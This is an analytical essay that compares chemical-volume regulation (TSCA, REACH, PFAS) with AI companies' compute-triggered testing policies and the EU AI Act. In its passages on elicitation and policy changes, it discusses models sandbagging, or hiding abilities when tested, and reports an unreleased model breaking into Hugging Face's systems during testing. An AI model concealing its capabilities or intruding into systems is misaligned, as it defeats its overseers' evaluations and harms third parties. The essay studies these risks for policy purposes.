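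A court case has shown a limit of this tool. Inhance Technologies had treated plastic containers with fluorine for about forty years when EPA discovered that the process created toxic compounds. EPA classified the process as a significant new use and issued orders prohibiting it. On March 21, 2024, a federal appeals court struck down the orders because such a long-standing process was not a new use. EPA could still act under its powers over existing chemicals, but those require a much longer procedure.

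A company that plans to make 10,000 kilograms or less of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption that replaces the full 90-day review with a 30-day one. The exemption covers only the company that applied and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, only the purposes that company described.

### From silence to a decision

Until 2016, a company could start production after 90 days if EPA did nothing. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency made a formal risk determination on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80%, which could then go to market. Dropping a chemical often meant that reviewers saw no concern, but the law did not require them to reach a conclusion.

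A reform in June 2016 required EPA to make an affirmative finding on every notice. The agency must decide whether the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, may present one, or does present one, or whether it has too little information to tell. If EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. Congress had turned a notify-and-wait rule into something close to a licence, as it did for drugs in 1962.

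EPA's figures to April 1, 2025 show how the reviews ended.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, at least until the company supplies more data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

Outright refusals are rare, and the court overturned nine of the 23. The true number of failed applications is probably higher, since some companies withdraw when they expect a refusal. The large share of restrictions suggests that requiring a decision makes officials examine chemicals more closely, though it doesn't prove that each restriction prevented harm. EPA can also restrict a chemical simply because it lacks information.

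EPA's decisions have varied a lot under the same statute. It cleared 66% of completed notices without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 and 14% in 2023. It denied none of the 309 exemption applications it completed in 2019, but 119 of 304 in 2022. Requiring an affirmative finding forces officials to decide but leaves them wide discretion over how much risk to accept.

The reform also increased the agency's workload about fivefold, by its own estimate, and a queue built up. For a queue of stable length, a simple formula gives the average time that a case spends in it:

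average time ≈ open cases ÷ cases completed per year.

EPA had 427 open notices on April 1, 2025. It had completed 216 in the previous fiscal year, and at that rate the open notices would take about two years to clear. Companies were holding up 136 of them. The other 291 would still take about sixteen months, while the legal limit is 90 days, which EPA can extend to 180.

In a later count by the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, 409 of 446 open cases had passed 90 days by January 2026, and 307 had passed a year. Slow cases are overrepresented among open ones, so these figures overstate the typical wait. But the queue, including exemption applications, grew slightly from 564 in April 2025 to 571 on June 1, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

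### What tonnage misses

Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, but a poor one for substances that do not break down. The best-known are PFAS, thousands of compounds used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that the most durable PFAS remain in the environment for a very long time.

If companies release E tonnes of a substance a year and it has a half-life of h years, the amount in the environment after t years is

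(E × h ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 0.5^(t/h)).

If 100 tonnes of a substance with a half-life of one month are added each year, the amount present levels off at about 12 tonnes. If one tonne of a substance with a half-life of a century is added each year, the amount reaches about 42 tonnes after fifty years and is still rising. REACH would require far more tests for the first substance than for the second.

Small amounts matter more when a substance is also toxic at very low concentrations. In 2024 EPA set a limit of 4 nanograms per litre of drinking water for PFOA, one of the most studied PFAS. Spread evenly, one tonne of PFOA would bring 250 cubic kilometres of water to that limit, about half the volume of Lake Erie. A European company can make just under a tonne of a new PFAS each year without registering it. REACH requires a simple test of whether a substance breaks down at one tonne a year, but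 normally doesn't require fuller breakdown studies, or studies of build-up in fish, until 100 tonnes.

Both systems have added routes that depend less on volume. The EU can restrict a substance at any tonnage, and it can list one as a substance of very high concern because it persists and accumulates in living things, without proof that it is toxic. REACH's original timetable considered both tonnage and hazard. *What applies after 31.5.2018*, from the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance, explains that the first deadline, in November 2010, covered older substances made at 1,000 tonnes or more and known carcinogens from one tonne. In the United States, EPA made PFAS ineligible for the low-volume exemption in December 2024. It had already issued a rule in October 2023 that required companies to report PFAS they had made or imported since 2011, with no minimum quantity. Bergeson (2026)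 was still discussing the rule's possible next steps in *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*

Another problem concerns the link between exposure and harm. Toxicologists usually give animals high doses and work downwards until they see no effect, on the assumption that a smaller dose does less harm. Some hormones, and chemicals that imitate them, have a non-monotonic dose response, which means that the effect rises with dose over one range and falls over another. A simple model multiplies a response that grows with the dose d by one that fades as cells stop reacting:

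effect = d/(d + 1) × 10/(d + 10).

The effect is 9% of the theoretical maximum at a dose of 0.1, 58% at a dose of 3, and 9% again at a dose of 100. A researcher who tested only the highest and lowest doses would miss the peak. Tamoxifen, a breast-cancer drug, shows such a pattern in the laboratory, where low concentrations can stimulate cancer cells that higher concentrations suppress.

Scientists disagree about how often this happens in whole animals. In a 2013 draft review, EPA accepted that such curves exist but considered them uncommon for the kinds of harm that regulators measure. If EPA is right, the curves are a reason to test more doses of chemicals that act on hormones, but a weak argument against tonnage bands in general.

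REACH also assesses mainly one substance at a time, although people absorb many together. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a proposal to set an acceptable total risk and divide it among substances according to their contribution. EU law does not yet require this.

### Why lawmakers still use it

Tonnage is easy to verify. Officials can check it against invoices, production records and customs declarations before anyone has run a toxicity test. It is also a rough measure of exposure, since a substance made in thousands of tonnes usually reaches more people than one made in kilograms. Sales grow with tonnage too, so the most expensive tests fall on the companies that can best afford them. A trigger based on hazard would be more accurate, but officials would need to know the hazard before they could apply it.

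Companies can still manipulate their reported tonnage. A company facing a demand for new animal studies might report that its production has fallen into a lower band. Since July 2022, companies that lower their band after receiving a draft decision have had to prove their volume, according to ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account* (2022). Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2021), written for the European chemical industry, has advised since its June 2025 revision that each such case be assessed individually, because one calendar year's figure is not enough.

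The quality of the data is a more serious weakness. About three-quarters of the dossiers that ECHA examined in detail in 2018 lacked important safety information. ECHA picks dossiers where it suspects gaps, so the share across all dossiers was probably lower. But the deficient dossiers had passed the completeness check, and the substances they covered were legally on the market. The EU responded in 2020 by raising the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must examine from 5% to 20%.

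### Effects on innovation

Companies now submit far fewer new chemicals for American review. Premanufacture notices averaged 617 a year over fiscal years 2010 to 2015, based on figures in EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. They averaged 179 a year over 2019 to 2024, a drop of 71%. Industry groups blame slow reviews.

That is probably part of the explanation, since notices had already fallen to 416 in 2017. The steepest drop came later, from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in 2019. EPA raised its fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 on the first day of fiscal year 2019, which may have discouraged companies from filing for chemicals they might never make. Many notices never lead to a product, but the number of companies reporting that they had begun production also fell, from 289 in 2017 to 124 in 2024, so the decline was not limited to speculative filings.

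Companies have also moved towards the lighter procedure, with exemption applications rising from 48% of valid submissions in 2017 to 56% in 2024. Some useful chemicals may therefore stay below 10 tonnes a year because full review takes too long, and this loss would not show up in a count of refusals.

Europe's earlier experience suggests that the position of the threshold matters too. Before REACH, companies had to notify authorities of new substances from 10 kilograms a year, while more than 100,000 substances already on the market could stay there largely untested. By 2001 companies had notified only about 2,700 new substances. The old law gave them a reason to keep using familiar chemicals, including dangerous ones. REACH raised the threshold for new substances to one tonne a year and gradually brought the old ones under the same system. An AI law that placed heavy duties on new models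 and exempted all existing ones would similarly give companies a reason to keep using the old models.

### Reform plans in 2026

The European Commission promised a thorough revision of REACH in 2020 and abandoned it on April 27, 2026. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that an internal review board had rejected the first draft in September 2025. Environment commissioner Jessika Roswall said that reopening the law would "not be helpful" when industry needed certainty (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). Germany's chemical industry association welcomed the decision. The environmental and health groups EEB and HEAL (2026) asked the Commission for other measures to protect people from the most harmful chemicals.

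The Commission can still amend the technical annexes, which list the tests, without passing a new law. It could do so to require more data in the lowest tonnage bands. By September it had not announced which changes it would pursue, according to Lorusso. Roswall said in April that the proposed PFAS restriction could still come by the end of 2026, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

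In the United States, both chambers of Congress considered drafts aimed at faster reviews. Borst (2026) writes in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that the House version of January 2026 would make it harder for EPA to request more time. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would also narrow the uses that EPA considers. It covers intended and known uses, but other foreseeable uses only if they are "more likely than not" to occur. That standard suits ordinary products better than catastrophic risks, because EPA could ignore a use with a 40% probability even if it might kill many people.

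A Senate draft followed in February. It focused on new chemicals and would extend EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). In September, a stopgap spending law kept the fees going (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, which *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) calls a sea change. The Republican drafts are therefore unlikely to pass in their present form.

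### Adapting tonnage duties to AI

A chemical's properties stay the same as production grows. A test on a few grams of solvent remains valid at 1,200 tonnes, so REACH can add tests in each tonnage band and keep the earlier results. A larger AI model, however, may have abilities that the smaller one lacked, so its developer would have to repeat the old tests at every scaling step as well as run new ones.

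REACH's tenfold bands would also be too wide. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would take about 20 months to cross one, and Snell and colleagues could forecast abilities across a fourfold increase at most. With narrower bands, companies would still know in advance when the next duty will arrive and could budget for it, which is the main advantage of tonnage.

An AI law also needs to require testing before further growth. REACH lets production grow while the company gathers the evidence for its new band, but EPA sometimes limits a new chemical to a certain volume until the company submits further tests. An AI law could likewise let a developer train or release models only up to the next step until it submitted its test results. A dangerous ability could still appear between two steps, but the developer would have to test for it before continuing to a larger model or wider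 release. The cap matters more for AI than for chemicals because a trained model keeps its abilities, while a chemical company can cut production the next year.

Rules for new uses would cover dangers that arise without an increase in compute. For instance, a developer might have to give notice before connecting an existing model to laboratory equipment or letting it run AI research without supervision. The Inhance case is a reason to write such a rule so that it also covers a use that began before anyone recognised the danger. Otherwise a company could continue a risky practice because it started early.

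EPA receives about 500 submissions a year. An AI authority would receive far fewer, but it would still need enough specialists to make a positive finding on each model without a queue like EPA's.

Small models need their own route into regulation, as small quantities of PFAS do. A model trained mainly on biological data could help design a pathogen while using a tiny fraction of a general-purpose system's compute. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Such a low threshold works only for dangers that someone has already identified. For other small models, a duty to report dangerous abilities whenever anyone finds them would catch some of what compute thresholds miss, without requiring every small developer to test in advance.

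## Company policies that test at each multiple of compute

In 2023 and 2024, three AI companies adopted voluntary rules that work rather like tonnage bands, but with much narrower steps. OpenAI planned to test its models for dangerous abilities every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic every time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind every time it grew sixfold. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their main tests to model releases instead, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind.

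### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the reasoning behind such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under an if-then commitment, if a model gains a specified capability, its developer must delay release or further development until specified protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure users couldn't easily obtain that guidance.

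Karnofsky mainly argues that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the rule. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by accepting it, because the restrictions would not apply until then, while someone who expects such models next year gets a promise of protection. Companies can prepare the protections in advance, and regulators can later adopt whatever has worked.

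The commitment is useful only if the developer notices when a model meets the condition. A capability could emerge abruptly after one test and before the next, so the companies used scaling steps to limit how much a model could change between tests.

### The original rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and placed Anthropic's models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

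OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set a smaller multiple. OpenAI planned to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

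In May 2024 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set the widest step between tests, a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company estimated that such an increase meant a model with roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters. It wrote that it was "aiming" to test at each step and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is weaker than a promise. It planned to have the system running by early 2025.

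| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute that triggers a test | Fourfold | More than twofold | Sixfold |
| Time limit | Three months | None for tests, but a monthly risk report to leadership and the board | Three months of fine-tuning |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No stated multiple | Sixfold |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" | Hold release or development, or add measures such as more precise tests |

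### The safety buffer

If a test could detect only models that were already dangerous, its warning would come too late for a model that became dangerous between two tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore wanted tests that would give an early warning. Both chose a sixfold buffer, so a model would trigger the warning by the time it had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

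Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. In the worst case, the developer runs a check just below D/6, when the result is still reassuring. Under Anthropic's rule, the next check comes at four times that level, or about 0.67 D. That check triggers a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model is dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue during the tests, which can take a long time.

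Google DeepMind's step was as large as its buffer, so in the worst case its next check would come at D, just as the model became dangerous, and the company would have no time to run the test or respond to the result. OpenAI gave no multiple for a buffer but planned to act on forecasts as well as test results. If it had combined a threefold buffer with its twofold step, it would have had the same 1.5-fold margin as Anthropic.

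This approach requires a test that models reliably pass at a sixth of the dangerous scale. Such a test is possible only if the dangerous ability improves gradually or if some easier skill always appears before it by a known margin of scale. The test would have to predict the ability across a sixfold increase in scale, while the forecasts by Snell and colleagues covered a fourfold increase at most.

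Measuring effective compute has a related weakness. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a set of test texts. Loss improves smoothly even when particular skills do not, so it works well for spacing out capability checks but gives little warning of their results.

### How often the checks fall due

The time between checks depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between checks = 12 × ln(step) ÷ ln(growth per year).

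The first row below assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, slightly more than Heim and Koessler reported, and that better algorithms add nothing to effective compute. The second row assumes that better algorithms also multiply effective compute by three each year, which makes the annual growth 15-fold. The third row doubles the pace of the second, in line with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. At that pace, two years of 15-fold growth happen in one year, so effective compute grows 225-fold a year.

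| Growth in effective compute per year | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 15-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 225-fold | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4 months |

The last row is a rough extrapolation, since METR measured test scores and not effective compute directly. Even so, it suggests that testing at each multiple of compute has an advantage over annual inspection, because tests become more frequent when progress speeds up.

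Faster growth also leaves less time to respond. Anthropic's margin of 1.5 lasts about three months at fivefold annual growth, less than two months at 15-fold and less than one at 225-fold. At the two faster rates, a company that needed three months to strengthen its security would have to start the work before an alarm or stop training after it.

### An ability that fits between two checks

Imagine an ability whose success rate rises from 5% to 95% while effective compute grows threefold. A standard S-shaped curve with this property is

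success rate = x^5.36 ÷ (1 + x^5.36),

where x is effective compute divided by the amount at which the model succeeds half the time.

If a company following the fourfold rule tests at x = 0.125, 0.5 and 2, the success rate is about one in 70,000 at the first test, about 2% at the second and 98% at the third. The record would show two near-zero results followed by near-perfect performance, although the curve is smooth.

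Suppose a model's success rate rises sharply over a threefold increase in compute, and the rise is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle between checks. The rise then falls entirely between two checks about 21% of the time if the developer tests at each fourfold increase in compute, and about 39% of the time if it tests at each sixfold increase. If it tests at each doubling, at least one check falls during the rise, but the only one might come near the end, when the model already succeeds most of the time.

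A buffer based on the same task would not help. If the model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate, a sixfold compute buffer requires an alarm at x = 1/6, where the model succeeds about once in 15,000 attempts. Few tests are large enough to detect that. The warning would have to come from an easier task, such as one step of a longer job, and testers would have to know in advance which step mattered. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that the company might fail to anticipate what was coming exactly when something discontinuous happened.

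Anthropic planned for a missed warning. If a model surpassed the next safety level during training, the company would immediately restrict access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. If it found that a released model was more capable than the tests had suggested, it would stop offering the model to new customers and review existing uses. A law that requires tests at each scaling step needs a similar provision, because even a well-designed testing schedule can miss a sudden rise in capability.

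### Gains that do not show up as training compute

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which its safety team discovers a much more effective way of prompting. The team then revises its forecasts to expect "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The discovery took no extra training compute, so a rule that counted only compute would not have required a new test.

Further training and tools can have the same effect. Heim and Koessler reported gains from such improvements equivalent to as much as 20 times the training compute. Gains that large would more than use up a sixfold buffer without triggering a compute-based check. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting a model as level 3 if extra work, at less than 1% of the cost of training it, could make it dangerous. The three-month limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind served the same purpose, since they applied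 even if the underlying model had not grown.

These policies also have a gap around inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. A reasoning model that fails at a task with a small compute budget may succeed when a user pays for much longer thinking or many parallel attempts. A test result is therefore valid only up to the budget the testers used. A law could require developers to report that budget and repeat the test if users later get a much larger budget.

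### Tests that underestimate a model

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model with safety training may refuse a dangerous request it could easily fulfil, and a tester might mistake the refusal for inability. Models partway through training are also hard to test because they have not yet had the fine-tuning that makes their skills usable.

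OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with refusals by testing versions of a model that almost never refuse. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use, since people keep finding better methods. That is sensible, but it makes negative results hard to use. Most decisions to release a model depend on showing that it lacks some ability, which a lower bound cannot do.

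OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. According to the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This shifts the burden of proof, much as the 1938 drug law let officials refuse a drug for lack of information. It is probably the most useful provision in any of these policies for capabilities that appear abruptly, but OpenAI describes it as something it has done out of caution and does not promise to do it every time.

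Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic anticipated in 2023 that a more advanced model might conceal its abilities under certain kinds of testing. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it would either find a way to elicit the concealed abilities or assume a cautious upper bound on them. More frequent checks help when a test misses an ability by chance or bad timing, but they help much less with sandbagging because the same behaviour can spoil every check. This makes evidence from ordinary use more important.

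### What became of the steps

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using each twofold increase in compute as a trigger for testing. Its framework now covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model planned for external release, and agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI also tests a model during development if the company's forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it built automated tests that could keep up.

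Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the newest on its *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026, sets no fixed multiple in its section on risk assessment. The company runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety. "Alert thresholds" have replaced the sixfold buffer, and the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes too fast.

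Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, kept the fourfold step but lengthened the time limit from three months to six. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, relied more on time intervals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, describes reports every three to six months on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic had issued three more revisions by the end of May.

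These changes correct a weakness, since compute had become a poorer guide to what models could do, but they also give the companies more discretion. Anyone with the compute figures can work out whether a fourfold check was due, whereas the company itself judges whether a model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold or "meaningful new capabilities". If a capability appears abruptly, the company may have no reason to suspect beforehand that a test is necessary.

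OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It uses about 20% more computing, which is a large overhead, but the rule covers a whole class of models, so nobody has to predict which of them will be dangerous.

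In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the "critical" level. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite of the framework after concluding that its new model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on September 1. The if-then rule partly worked, since OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. But it had to work out some of the protections after the ability had arrived, whereas Karnofsky's scheme depends on preparing them beforehand.

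Later that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Requirements that apply to each training run or stage can catch changes that testing only at set multiples of compute would miss, though an ability could still appear partway through a run.

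### Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

The strictest part of Anthropic's original policy was its commitment to pause. The company promised to stop scaling up, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to stop. In a footnote, the company rejected the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable if rivals' models are just as dangerous, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

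Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The company would publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. The policy now also recommends steps the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low.

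Anthropic's main reason was competition. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the political climate. Firstpost quotes its complaint that policy had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", while federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

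Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. He still gave it some credit for saying so openly, which he thought was better than breaking the promise silently or changing the policy just before a release.

A pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival reaches the same ability a month later, so the competitive argument has some force. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, as its footnote shows, and promised to pause anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the pause among the central elements of the first version. If a dangerous ability had appeared suddenly, Anthropic might have needed to pause at short notice, when it would have lost the most by stopping. The original policy let Anthropic's board change the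 rules after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

Anthropic still restrains itself unilaterally in some ways. In November 2026 it adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research. OpenAI's framework has included an exception for competition since 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the exception more than a general appeal to competition would, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

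A rule that binds every company largely removes the competitive objection, at least within the countries that adopt it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for such a rule, which would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Du and colleagues saw several abilities begin to improve at a loss of 2.2 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.

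This would bring back scaling steps, measured by how well a model predicts text instead of by training effort. Like any trigger based on loss, it would require companies to use a common set of texts. Perplexity also could fail to reflect gains from reinforcement learning and tools, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to demonstrate to pass the check.

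## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold with a duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to train or release the model, and does not have to wait for the Commission to reply.

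### Which models the rules cover

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That harm can be actual or reasonably foreseeable, so a risk can meet the definition before anyone has been hurt.

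High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This standard changes as models improve, and nobody can apply it before a model exists, so the Act adds a fixed compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (online edition of the law as of July 27, 2026), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. American reporting laws use a threshold ten times higher.

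The compute threshold only creates a presumption. A model below it can still qualify if tests show that it matches the most advanced models, and its developer then has the same duty to notify.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The notification must include information showing that the model has met or will meet the threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, lawmakers required notice this early because developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power well in advance.

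A developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the argument must rest on what the model can do. Before training, the developer can only forecast this. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that such forecasts fail more often than they succeed, so the Commission has good reason to be sceptical of arguments made before training.

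The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

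The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting what EU law calls a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would grow by about 40% in three months and double in six. This procedure is much faster than the American rulemaking described earlier, although the Commission also needs time to prepare the change. As of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

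### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* shows, the systemic risks include those that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use.

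These provisions do not specify how often a developer should test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

The Code's safety chapter calls for each company to write a framework that divides every systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. If the estimate is right, the company and the Commission can prepare the safeguards in advance, as Karnofsky's if-then commitments require. If an ability arrives abruptly, the estimate will probably be wrong, but a company that has already described the tier will at least know what to test for.

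Companies must also run lighter checks at "trigger points" during development. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power a model can use to answer, or the tools it can use. These options cover several gains that purely compute-based steps miss. But each company chooses its own points, and the Code sets no maximum distance between them. A company could test at every doubling of effective compute or much less often, and the Commission would have to argue that the company's choice was inadequate.

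Before release, the company completes a full risk assessment and writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It should send the report by the day of release to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The company must update the report when it has reason to think its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

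The first companies to sign the Code, in summer 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties, but the AI Office must judge its methods without the Code's common format.

### One training run from plan to release

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^27 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. It would use 10^25 operations a day and reach the threshold after about one day. Two weeks later, it would have used about 15 times the threshold, so the duty to notify has to begin when the company plans the run.

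| Date | Event | What the company must do | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Managers approve the run | Notify by January 15 | Receive the notice; it has no power to refuse |
| February 1 | Training begins | Assess and mitigate risks, on the Commission's reading of the Act | Ask for information |
| February 2 | Compute passes 10^25 | Nothing new, since it has already notified | Ask for information |
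| March to May | Training continues | Run the lighter checks, if it signed the Code | Demand access to the model, though lawyers dispute this before release |
| June and July | Further training and internal use | Keep assessing risks, though the extent of the duty is disputed | The same |
| August | Full evaluation | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | In urgent cases, keep the model off the market if there is evidence of an infringement |
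| September 1 | Release | Hand over the Model Report, if it signed the Code | Ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing |

The Commission gets the first notice eight months before release, far earlier than it would under a rule that started at release. However, the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn that a large model is coming but very little about what it will be able to do.

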